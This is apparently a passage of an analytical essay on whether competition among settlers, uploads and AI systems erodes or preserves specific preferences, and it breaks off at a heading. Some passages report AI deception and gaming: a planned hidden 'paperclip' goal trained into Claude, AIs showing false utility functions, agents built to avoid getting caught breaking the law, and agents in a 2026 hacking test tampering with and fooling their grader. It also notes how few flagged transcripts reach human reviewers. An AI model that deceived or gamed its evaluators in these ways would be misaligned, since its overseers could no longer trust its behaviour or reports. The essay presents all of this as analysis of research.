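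He also warns against mistaking the spread of one habit for success. Suppose people work to make the colour purple more common. Purple may spread for a while, but if their efforts leave them with fewer successors than their rivals, its promoters will dwindle and purple will eventually decline too.

The prediction fits well with Samuelson and Swinkels's account, in which inborn tastes make up for a poor understanding of causes. But Hanson's argument is weaker against a settler with a distant plan. He says evolved beliefs and values should be "behaviorally-equivalent" to accurate beliefs and a wish for many descendants. A settler that intends to expand as fast as possible and then build one particular kind of village behaves in just this way until it starts building. Its rule for handling new situations during the race is nearly as simple as a locust's.

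So selection may remove muddled desires that hinder growth without removing exact plans for after the expansion. It would remove those plans only if they interfered with expansion at some point, or if competition continued after the settlers began to carry them out.

Hanson thinks the outcome he predicts can be avoided only by nearly stopping the changes that drive selection. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and would last only until that civilisation met expansionist aliens. He also fears that such a civilisation would slowly decay, and he doesn't think the attempt is worth it. In a note added to the essay, he accepts that several stable outcomes may be possible, including one in which the behaviour that produces the most descendants also serves some other set of values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for that outcome over long periods.

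### When allies can see what you want

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They consider artificial general intelligences, machines with broad, human-like abilities, that can rewrite their own utility functions. As Bostrom noted, an agent might change its aims to win the trust of partners who can see what it wants. For example, an AI that visibly hated breaking promises could make deals that nobody would offer to one that wanted only paperclips.

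Miller and colleagues then imagine a "hyper-competitive" environment. Many AIs need the same limited resources to survive, and an AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. They all have the same technology and no agreement to limit competition. Each day an AI meets another and can gain by cooperating, but the two can trust each other only if their utility functions show that they will cooperate. Let p be the weight an AI's utility function gives to influencing others in this way, which leaves 1 − p for everything else. If a higher p brings more resources and many AIs are close to starvation, p should rise towards one. The survivors would then have almost the same utility function, which would give almost no weight to their original aims.

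This is a thought experiment with strong assumptions, and Miller and colleagues describe several exceptions. The best utility function near a black hole may differ from the best one in the empty space between galaxies. A single master function could still specify what to value in each place, but an AI might store only the part it needed.

A mixture of utility functions may also be stable. Suppose two AIs meet over a prize worth 10. An aggressive AI takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive AIs share it equally, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 5 each on average. If the share of aggressive AIs is a, an aggressive AI expects 10 − 15a and a passive one expects 5 − 5a. These are equal when a is one half. Passive AIs do better when a is above one half and aggressive ones do better when it is below, so both types survive.

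An AI's original aim may also keep a little weight. An AI that started out wanting paperclips would probably have agreed to change only if later changes also led to more paperclips. During the race, a weight of one part in a thousand on paperclips would hardly affect what it did. If the race ended and the AI was secure, though, it might value more influence over others so little that its remaining preference for paperclips determined what it built.

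Finally, the AIs could agree to cap p. Each would be tempted to cheat, for instance by secretly showing one neighbour a more accommodating utility function. The others might detect the cheating, because utility functions must be at least partly visible for any of this to work.

### Are the winning aims coarse or fine-grained?

Hanson expects simple aims, such as "more descendants", which take only a few words to state. Settlers with such aims are indifferent to almost everything that people argue about. A settler who wants only descendants doesn't care whether those descendants sing, what they look like or how they organise their villages, except where this affects their numbers.

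But the same aim is very demanding about quantity. If a settler's satisfaction is proportional to the number of galaxies it holds, a tenth of the galaxies it could have had gives it a tenth of the possible value. With many rivals of similar strength, nearly every likely future falls far short of its best one. This preference is highly specific by the measure used for the diamond maximiser, although a great many different societies would satisfy it equally well.

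Competition could also require settlers to have fine-grained preferences about growth. Tiny advantages add up over many generations, so it would help settlers to notice them. They would gain nothing from preferring one of two hymns that take equally long to sing. Similarly, an AI with the aims Miller and colleagues describe would have to be exact about how trustworthy it appeared to others but could be indifferent to most other things.

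### The tastes that slow settlers down

A preference for certain stars is among the most dangerous a settler can have, though the danger depends on how close together stars are. Suppose only one star in a hundred is acceptable. The nearest acceptable star is then typically about 4.6 times as far away as the nearest star. In a sparse region where an ordinary flight already loses 999 of every 1,000 seeds, a settler would have to send about 84 trillion seeds 4.6 times as far for one to arrive. Where stars are so dense that every seed passes thousands of them anyway, the same preference might make almost no difference.

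Hanson's settlers behave much like the foraging animals in this respect. At the leading edge, where every oasis is free, they do best by choosing only the kind that supports the fastest expansion. Further back, where others have taken the good oases, they accept poorer kinds. A settler would lose ground by accepting any oasis at the edge or by holding out for the best kind further back.

Preferences about how the journey goes are also a handicap. Settlers who want to leave every planet as they found it cannot turn planets into seeds. Those who want to enjoy music and leisure along the way give up resources at every stop, even if they enjoy all music equally. Settlers who want to see their own village built within their lifetime also use resources before the race is over.

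Competition at the frontier would have much less effect on preferences that matter only after settlement. A settler might want a single dialect, one way of baking bread and houses of a certain blue, and regard anything else as nearly worthless. If it can describe all this in a small file, trust its successors to follow the file and defend its land once expansion ends, it can expand as fast as a settler who would be happy with any village, so selection would favour neither.

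## Digital workers in a crowded economy

Minds that run on computers could copy themselves, so their population could grow much faster than that of settlers spreading onto free land. They would soon use up whatever hardware and energy they had, and each would then have to earn enough to cover its own running costs. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what such competition might do to the things people live for. The minds he discusses are uploads, computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to think and act as the original people would.

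### How copying drives income down

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom argues that the economy has done so for two centuries partly because people have far fewer children than they could support, and partly because children take so long to grow up. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, and few people do. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman. If technology and society stood still, Bostrom would expect people to evolve either a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of contraception.

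Uploads could multiply quickly without waiting for evolution. A copy is an adult from the start, and the population might double in a few days. Suppose it doubles every week while the economy doubles every four weeks. In four weeks there are sixteen times as many uploads and twice as much output, so average income falls to an eighth of its starting level. An average income that started at a thousand times the cost of running an upload would fall to that cost in just over thirteen weeks, so no welfare programme could guarantee everyone an income for long.

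In such an economy, a costly taste can eventually force its owner to shut down, as well as reducing its share of wealth. Say that hardware and power cost a worker 100 a day and that competition has driven pay down to 100. A worker who spends 1% of the day writing poetry earns 99. With a year's running costs saved, it can cover the shortfall for a hundred years, and must then stop writing or stop running. Bostrom distinguishes dying out in this way from becoming an ever smaller part of a growing population. He would consider either outcome a disaster, because the fitter agents would use up resources that others could have put to better use.

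A digital poet that owns enough hardware to live on the rent does not need wages, so its taste could last as long as it kept its property. But Bostrom doubts that such owners could stop more efficient rivals from taking that property.

### Nobody to enjoy it, or no time to

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, researchers learn to separate minds into modules and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts stops running its own arithmetic module and rents time on a specialist one. It then does the same with language, and eventually hires an executive module to manage its affairs according to its goals. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but more efficient rivals gradually replace them. The result could be a rich and intricate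 society with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

Bostrom does not claim that this will happen. The most efficient bundle of modules might turn out to be about as large as a human mind, if the mathematical, language and executive modules all have to fit one another. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that once engineers can copy modules freely and send signals between them at high speed.

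In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose their leisure. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake. These inclinations helped our ancestors survive and breed, but future fitness may depend on dull, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom does not discuss how exact the uploads' tastes would be, but his scenarios seem to threaten different kinds of preference. Outsourcing removes the wish to do things oneself, but a wish for a particular outcome could survive, because the executive module works from a record of the upload's goals, and that record could describe one exact kind of village. Endless work removes any taste that takes time to satisfy, whether or not it is exact. The workers who remain might still care about very small differences, such as a change in the eighth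 decimal place.

### Costly displays

People danced, joked and told stories when they were very poor, so modern abundance can't fully explain why they do such things. One theory is that these displays are signals that are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can grow an enormous tail, so a peahen who likes enormous tails gets a fit mate. If signals like this remained useful, competition might preserve song and dance, and presumably also audiences who can tell a good performance from a poor one.

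Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without attracting mates. Future agents may also have ways to prove their worth that use fewer resources. Professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to designer suits, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Finally, the displays that survive might be ugly or otherwise not worth having. The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, for example, destroyed huge amounts of property at ceremonies where chiefs competed for status.

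Auditing could make a taste useless. In a made-up example, a contract is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and writing a fine sonnet costs a capable worker 4 and an incapable one 12. Only capable workers write them, so an employer can safely hire anyone who does. If an audit costs 1 and reveals the same thing, capable workers will prefer the audit, and writing or judging sonnets will no longer help anyone find work.

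### The argument that every value goes

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the writer Scott Alexander (2014) extends this worry to competition of every kind. He describes a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1. If nobody filters the waste, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they start to copy him. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, each of them earns $600, less than if everyone had kept filtering, and the farmers who still filter earn $300.

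He also imagines rats that settle on an unspoilt island and spend their days making art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food all day have more young, until no rat makes art. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of notes on the essay, gives the general rule that when one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing a value they all share, the rest must do the same or be replaced. Spare resources and physical limits can slow the process, and competitors sometimes win by giving people what they want. Alexander thinks only coordination might hold the process back for good.

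In a later essay, *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its employees with robots and its chief executive with software. If software eventually owns it too, the company can keep making a profit while serving almost nothing that anybody wants.

The rule applies only to values that competitors can give up to gain an advantage. A rat that paints only in blue spends no more time away from food than one that paints in every colour, so both would starve. If the survivors can hum while they dig, a rat that insists on one tune may do as well as one that hums anything.

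*Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, points out that much also depends on whether a competitor can win by excelling in one respect or needs to be adequate in several. If voters care only about appearance, a candidate can do without policies, but if some insist on policies, the candidate needs both. Similarly, if employers needed workers to be quick, honest and pleasant company, some honesty and conversation would survive.

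### A thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts a less bleak world than Bostrom's, with an economy run by brain emulations, also called ems or uploads. He assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a few small adjustments, which would rule out the trade in modules. He expects this era to last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience it as one or two thousand years because it runs about a thousand times as fast as a human.

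In this world, nearly all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting services. Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Poverty moves them towards the values of farming societies, such as honour, order, religion and hard work, and away from leisure, travel and variety. Stronger competition also leads to fewer product varieties and plainer designs. Hanson thinks inclinations towards art, sex and parenting are more likely to weaken than vanish, and that the habits of mind that support social life will last longest. Ems still show off, but less than people do now, because they are poorer and know one another better.

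With fewer product varieties, ems with exact tastes would find it harder to satisfy them with goods that others design and make. But Hanson also expects ems to spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful virtual surroundings. A virtual room in one exact shade of blue need not take more computing power than one in any other shade, so a taste for that shade might not affect an em's chances of being selected.

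Copying would also change how common each taste is. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of copies of one person. If one person in a million has a certain taste, and it has nothing to do with productivity, the chance that any of the thousand originals has it is about 0.1%. If one of them does and the clans are equally large, a thousandth of all workers will have it, a thousand times the original share. Most rare tastes would disappear, while a few would become much more common because they happened to belong to somebody productive.

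One reader of *The Age of Em* (2016) argues that if copies of a few hundred people fill the world, their individual peculiarities will matter more than general trends. A critic on the economics site Econlib (2016) thinks they will matter less, because employers will mostly want copies of humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Choosing workers for their devotion to work would determine how much time they spent on their tastes, but would have less influence on what those tastes were.

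### Why competitors need not become alike

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that fierce competition makes everyone the same. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), he points to plankton, which compete intensely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. There is still a huge variety of them, and no single super-plankton has displaced the rest.

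One reason he gives is that improvements in an ability usually bring diminishing returns, so a leader finds it hard to pull away. Another is that every organism has limited energy, so it can't excel at everything and tends to specialise. A new species also creates niches for others. In an economy of uploads, for example, a clan of accountants might create work for a clan of auditors.

However, limited budgets favour generalists when returns to effort diminish. Suppose a worker divides one unit of effort between two tasks. If its output at each task is the square root of the effort it spends there, an equal split yields about 1.41 in total, whereas concentrating on one task yields 1. Specialists do better when returns increase. If output is the square of effort, for example, an equal split yields only 0.5, while concentrating still yields 1.

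Millidge puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. As a successful species spreads, others gain more by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. Suppose negotiators make up a share p of workers and earn 12 − 4p each, while everyone else earns 6 + 4p. At equal numbers the negotiators earn 10 and the others 8, so the negotiators increase. But the increase stops when they reach three quarters of the population, where both types earn 9, so they don't take over despite earning more at equal numbers.

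This mechanism preserves different ways of making a living. It protects a taste only if the taste helps its owner make a living in a rare way, or happens to be common among people who do. If negotiators and engineers are equally likely to enjoy opera, the balance between them doesn't affect how common that taste is.

### Values that help agents cooperate

Millidge argues that competition can't simply destroy values, because human values evolved under severe competition. A group whose members work together can beat people who fight alone. Affection and friendship help its members exchange favours, and anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist anyone who gains too much power. Play and curiosity help them explore. Cultures then turn these drives into teachable ideas, such as duty, justice and charity. He sees liberalism as another such invention, because it lets people who disagree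 cooperate.

Millidge thinks that such values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI agents might not meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI agents might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one of them | Some may become far more capable than others |
| Both sides can gain by dealing | Cooperation brings a reward | Agents with one aim each may have little to trade |
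| Cheating is possible, but others can deter it | Many values exist to deter it | Agents that read each other's minds may leave no room for cheating |
| Agents remember one another | Cheats lose future partners | Their memories may be better than ours |
| Agents communicate well | They can negotiate | They may exchange thoughts directly |
| Nobody can calculate every case | Rules such as "do not steal" save effort | They may work out exactly when betrayal pays |

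AI agents might also merge, which would leave no separate parties to cooperate. Millidge stresses that the strongest agent may still be much weaker than all the others together, so coalitions could work despite large differences in power.

Repeated games show why agents need memory. Two agents earn 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat. One that cheats a cooperator earns 5. Suppose a partner stops cooperating for good after one betrayal, and the chance of another meeting is always w. Lasting cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − w), and cheating is worth 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation is worth at least as much when w is one half or more. Many of Hanson's ems are copies that end after a short task, so a copy might never meet the same partner twice. However, he expects clans to have reputations, and a clan would lose future work if its copies disgraced it.

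The last condition in the table matters most for whether agents would value cooperation for its own sake. A participant in the discussion after the talk distinguishes caring about friends from acting like a friend because it is useful. People drop habits very quickly when they stop being useful, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar. An agent that cooperated only out of habit would betray its allies soon after it noticed that betrayal was to its advantage. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's account of inborn tastes as a substitute for understanding. Agents that understood cooperation perfectly could cooperate just as well without any taste for friendship.

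Even if cooperation continued, it might not include humans. Another participant compares such a society to a world of corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but which nobody cares about for their own sake. In reply, someone accepts that competition does not systematically produce goodness, but says that it can, and that it did in human evolution.

### Many answers to the same problem

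Even if competition explains why a drive exists, it may not explain the drive's exact form. One participant in the discussion of Millidge's talk objects that evolution could have found several sets of drives that led our ancestors to have children. Other tool-using, social omnivores might have instincts as different from ours "as a crab leg is from a mouse leg", though both legs are good for walking. Affection might be little more than associating certain companions with food, or it might also involve particular rituals, grooming, close attention to the other's signals, and a loyalty that applies only within the limits a culture sets for friendship.

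A population could therefore have highly specific tastes that selection never favoured over the alternatives. The participants do not develop this point, but a calculation shows how much might depend on chance. If a society needs twenty drives, and each could take any of ten equally useful forms, there are 10^20 equally fit combinations. Two societies that settled on their drives independently would, on average, have the same form for only two of the twenty.

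A taste that arose by chance need not be exact. People who happen to greet each other by bowing might be just as pleased by a song. But selection can sometimes favour an exact taste without favouring any particular one. Almost any long string of characters can serve as a password, but it keeps strangers out only if it must be entered exactly. Similarly, if a group uses a ritual to identify trustworthy partners, members who accept a near miss may end up trusting an impostor. They would then do better with a strict taste for their own ritual, even though another ritual could have served as well.

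Unlike the negotiators' trade, such a taste also does better as it becomes more common. Suppose two workers can cooperate only if both bow or both sing, and they meet at random. If 51% bow, a worker who bows can cooperate in 51% of meetings and one who sings in only 49%, so bowing spreads until everyone does it. If 51% had sung at the start, everyone would end up singing. Selection would then act against any newcomer with the other taste, even though neither ritual was better.

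A population can be diverse without any of its members having specific preferences. Suppose two worlds each have a thousand rituals. In the first, there are a thousand communities, and the members of each love their own ritual and find the others worthless. In the second, everybody enjoys all thousand and performs a different one each day. A traveller would see equal variety in both, but only people in the first world have specific preferences. The variety of plankton, or of trades in an economy, is therefore poor evidence of how specific any agent's preferences are. Uniformity is poor evidence too, since people in a world with a single ritual might accept nothing else or might happily try another.

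The alternatives need not be exactly equal in fitness, but the longer competition lasts, the closer they must be. A taste that slowed a clan's growth by 0.01% per year of the clan's experience could easily outlast Hanson's era, but it would almost disappear over 100,000 such years.

Such tastes might last longer if conditions keep changing. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, another reply to Alexander, summarises an argument by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that uncertainty and a changing environment mean no choice is always best. If bowing takes slightly less time in one period and singing takes slightly less in the next, their small advantages may cancel out, and communities that bow could last as long as communities that sing.

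## AI systems selected by their makers

People do much of the selecting among today's AI systems. A company trains many versions of a model, keeps the ones it prefers and shuts down the rest, and customers then decide which companies' models spread. A preference can therefore become common among AI systems because somebody wanted it, because it helped a product sell, or because nobody noticed it. Digital workers that had to earn their own running costs would instead face selection much as animals do.

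### Wild selection or breeding

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces would favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three, because models vary, some succeed more than others, and developers copy the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who can return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that such circumstances will exist between humans and far more capable machines.

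"Selfish" here describes how a system behaves, regardless of what it intends. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can sometimes also profit by breaking the law undetected, so its design will tend to spread. The argument is about scruples like obeying the law, and doesn't address what a selfish agent would eventually do with its gains.

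Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features. AI developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix, and they replace whole designs instead of making small random changes. Most importantly, engineers can partly foresee what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders may select for docility and obedience. A fiercely competitive market could favour obedient machines if customers want them.

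This reply works only if breeders can see the trait they are selecting. A customer who can't tell an honest agent from one whose dishonesty is never caught will buy whichever earns more. Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They think human societies could be in grave danger if superintelligent AIs "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing as wild organisms do.

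Breeding can weaken an exact taste, as it may have done with the Bengalese finches' ear for song, but it can also create one on purpose. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 plan by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to train a version of the company's Claude model with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to test whether standard training would then remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that training might destroy simple deception merely because it was inefficient. If so, the hidden goal would disappear because concealing it was inefficient, regardless of how exact the goal was.

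### When AI does some of the breeding

AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

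Humans directly review little of what the agents do. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

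Outside checks also have limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. METR cautioned that the gain might not extend to messier tasks. Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

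These figures measure who does the research, not who chooses a model's values. But AI graders could plausibly spread a taste that no human chose. Suppose a grader slightly favours a certain turn of phrase, so that models that use it are 1% more likely to survive each round of selection. The ratio of models that use the phrase to models that don't would be about 2.7 times its starting value after 100 rounds, and about 145 times after 500. The result might be as arbitrary as a peacock's tail, but Boudry and Friederich's distinction would still hold, because a capable agent would be doing the selecting rather than a blind process.

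### The argument from the small genome

Some people who debate whether AIs would make good successors argue that machines will have far more specific drives than ours. Evolution had to pass on human drives through the genome, which holds roughly 750 megabytes. Most of what a person knows forms in the brain after birth, and genes cannot easily refer to it. Evolution therefore had to rely on drives that could arise by chance mutation and that worked in many environments, such as a liking for sweetness. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers directly. A model with a trillion of them, at two bytes each, holds over 2,500 times as much information as a genome. If developers train it for narrow commercial purposes, it could acquire many very specific drives.

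This argument is about complexity more than specificity. A wish for as much diamond as possible is specific, but it is short enough to fit in any genome, as is a ten-digit telephone number. The genome also limits only inborn preferences. People aren't born attached to the exact wording of a creed, but they learn such attachments, and some have died for them. A model uses much of its capacity to store knowledge about the world, so its size is weak evidence of how detailed its aims are.

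Samuelson and Swinkels thought it much easier for evolution to give people a taste for carrots than a knowledge of vitamins. Training lacks this constraint and can instil complicated dispositions as well as simple ones, so if AI systems end up with simple aims, the reason must lie in what their training rewards.

### What a model of selection rewards

Some training rewards exactness. An automated test may fail a program for one wrong character, and a company may want its model to refuse one kind of request without exception. Other pressures favour generality, because the same model must help millions of people with tasks its makers did not anticipate.

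Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, offer a way to compare the two. Their agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example when somebody asks it to send a confidential document. The agent has many copies, which all face the same situation in each generation. A share f of them chooses the task, and the rest follow the rule. The environment then rewards one action, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took it leaves m successors, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task with probability p, the long-run growth rate is

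log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. If p is 0.8, a single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. A copy that follows the 80–20 mixture succeeds only 68% of the time. But if every copy always chooses the task, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. The best mixture spreads the risk, like the cautious gambler's bets in the earlier coin game.

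The growth an agent gives up by choosing some other f is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has the same role as c in earlier sections, but is measured per generation. The table uses p = 0.8.

| Share choosing the task (f) | Growth lost per generation | Size after 100 generations, relative to the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
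| 0.81 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |
| 0.85 | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.044 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | effectively nil |
| 1 | infinite | extinct, on average after 5 generations |

Small departures from the best mixture barely reduce growth, and near the optimum, doubling a departure roughly quadruples the reduction. Selection eliminates agents with an absolute commitment if the environment sometimes rewards the opposite. But if humans never reward the task, p is zero and the best policy is never to choose it, so selection can favour agents that always refuse it. The agents' final preferences affect growth only if they change f.

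This result depends heavily on all the copies sharing one verdict. If each customer judged its own copy separately, it would be best to always choose the action that is rewarded more often. If all the copies shared a verdict half the time, choosing that action 88% of the time would be best in this example. Nobody has measured which case is closest to the AI market, where a scandal may discredit every copy of a model but an ordinary mistake may lose only one customer.

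### Detailed rules, simple rules and accidents

Brennan and colleagues also compare a simple rule with a detailed one. Their simulated environment has 144 situations, which differ in how valuable the task is and how serious it would be to break a rule of conduct. In 60 of them, humans never reward the task. The simple rule gives the task and the rule of conduct the same weights in every situation. Even with the best weights, it loses 0.074 in growth per generation. It cannot respond to the task's value where humans make trade-offs and ignore that value where they don't, so a valuable enough task will always lead it to break the rule of conduct. The detailed rule keeps a separate tally of rewards for each situation, and after 20,000 generations it loses only 0.005.

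But the detailed rule starts to do better than the simple one only after about 1,260 generations, when each situation has come up around nine times. Doubling the number of situations of each kind doubles the detailed rule's expected loss at any given later time. In this model, then, selection favours detailed dispositions when experience is plentiful and varied, and simple ones when it is scarce. Evolved senses followed a similar pattern, since more frequent choices justified finer discrimination, and in both cases selection acts on resolution rather than specificity.

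Selection can't shape behaviour in situations that never arise. In a new situation, the detailed rule falls back on its starting disposition. A version that generalises from similar situations depends on a measure of similarity that its rewards may never have tested. Training can also affect behaviour unrelated to its target. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. Models hardly ever have to choose between two civilisations for a distant galaxy during training, so if a model has exact preferences about such things, it probably acquired them from human writing or as a side effect of training for something else.

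Later training can weaken an exact disposition. Suppose an agent that starts out undecided meets a situation 100 times and humans never reward the task. Under the tally rule, its chance of breaking the rule is then 1/102, or about 1%. If it next enters a test environment that rewards only the task, the chance rises to about 10% after 10 more encounters and reaches one half after 100. If humans had trained it for 200 encounters instead, it would take 200 encounters in the test environment to reach one half. Brennan and colleagues find that a limited memory makes such training easier to undo. They tested only small neural networks and do not claim that commercial language models learn this way.

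### Whether current models have detailed preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tried to measure the preferences of language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500 described in words, and fitted a utility scale to the answers. On this scale, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

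Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 0.5, a model prefers an outcome that is better by 1 about 92% of the time, and one that is better by 0.1 only 56% of the time. The spreads therefore indicate how small a difference a model can reliably act on.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random once for each pair would produce circles in a quarter of triples. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

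However, a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. A person who doesn't care which of two identical cups to take may still reach for the left one 55% of the time, and with enough trials this will look like a stable preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised this kind of objection in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), and got different results when they let GPT-4o answer that it was indifferent.

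A more basic doubt is whether a language model wants anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that organisms have values because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a language model produces outputs for others and takes its goals from their requests. Heylighen thinks such models absorb human values from text without having any drive of their own. He also argues that no computer could evaluate a complete utility function for the real world, because there are too many possible combinations of circumstances. But a model could choose consistently among 500 outcomes without calculating such a function, and selection would act on those choices whether or not the model had a drive of its own.

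Recent behaviour by AI agents is also hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Brennan and colleagues report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, though investigators also found that some agents refused and some gave help that did not benefit them. The attention to the grading system could come from a drive for high scores or simply from the assigned task. Brennan and colleagues say these observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

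Even perfectly consistent choices would not reveal how specific a model's preferences are, because utilities fitted to choices have no natural zero. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 8 and 10, the middle one seems 80% as good as the best. Adding 90 to all three changes none of the choices, but the middle outcome now seems 98% as good. To find out whether a model regards near misses as nearly worthless, researchers would have to fix a zero, such as an empty universe, and offer the model gambles between that and the outcome it likes best.

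## A future without competition

When birds, investors, settlers or AI models compete, those that grow slowly risk being displaced. Suppose instead that agents keep their shares of the world's resources however slowly they grow. A preference that uses up 1% of an agent's income then leaves it 1% poorer every year but never causes it to be displaced. The future of fine-grained preferences would depend on whether any agents acquire them, whether those agents can satisfy them, and whether the preferences last for thousands of generations.

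### One government or many owners

Bostrom puts his hopes in a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This is one of the conditions that Assadi thinks could halt competition. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. Suppose a single country taxes its most efficient workers to support people who still have time for music and friendship. Unless this raises the country's total output, countries without the tax will grow faster, so selection will return at the level of countries. A government that foresees this may drop the tax before any rival overtakes it. A singleton can keep the tax because it has no rivals.

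The tax could be small. If a taste slows the growth of its holders' capital from 2% to 1.9% a year, an annual tax of 0.1% on everyone else's capital makes c zero. But the government would have to know who really had the taste, since anyone could avoid the tax by claiming to have it. The government would also protect only the tastes that its rulers or voters wanted to protect, and it could eliminate others by taxing their holders. Bostrom warns that an oppressive singleton might be permanent.

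Alternatively, the world could have many owners, each with territory that nobody else can take. This requires defence to be easier than attack. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guesses that the chance of that in space is perhaps 80%. Bostrom sees threats to such owners besides theft. Powerful agents might get the laws changed in their favour, and an owner's heirs might come to want other things. People might also leave it to one another to pay for something they all value. If keeping music alive costs 10 million and would be worth 100 to each of a million people, the total benefit would be ten times the cost. But one person's contribution of 10 makes almost no difference, so each is tempted to keep the money.

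Secure property does not keep shares constant either. The impatient traders in Blume and Easley's markets lost nearly everything because they spent it, even though nobody stole from them. Owners who live on a star's light still have the star afterwards, unlike those who sell it to pay for a chapel. Shares would stay the same only if owners could not sell or use up their property, or if they all saved at the same rate.

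The best arrangement for an agent with very fine-grained preferences depends on how much of the world those preferences cover. A small, secure estate is enough for an agent that wants one perfect village, but an agent that wants every village to follow its creed gets almost nothing from owning a thousandth of the world. Under a singleton, such an agent might get everything or nothing, depending on who is in charge.

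### Shoppers with more to choose from

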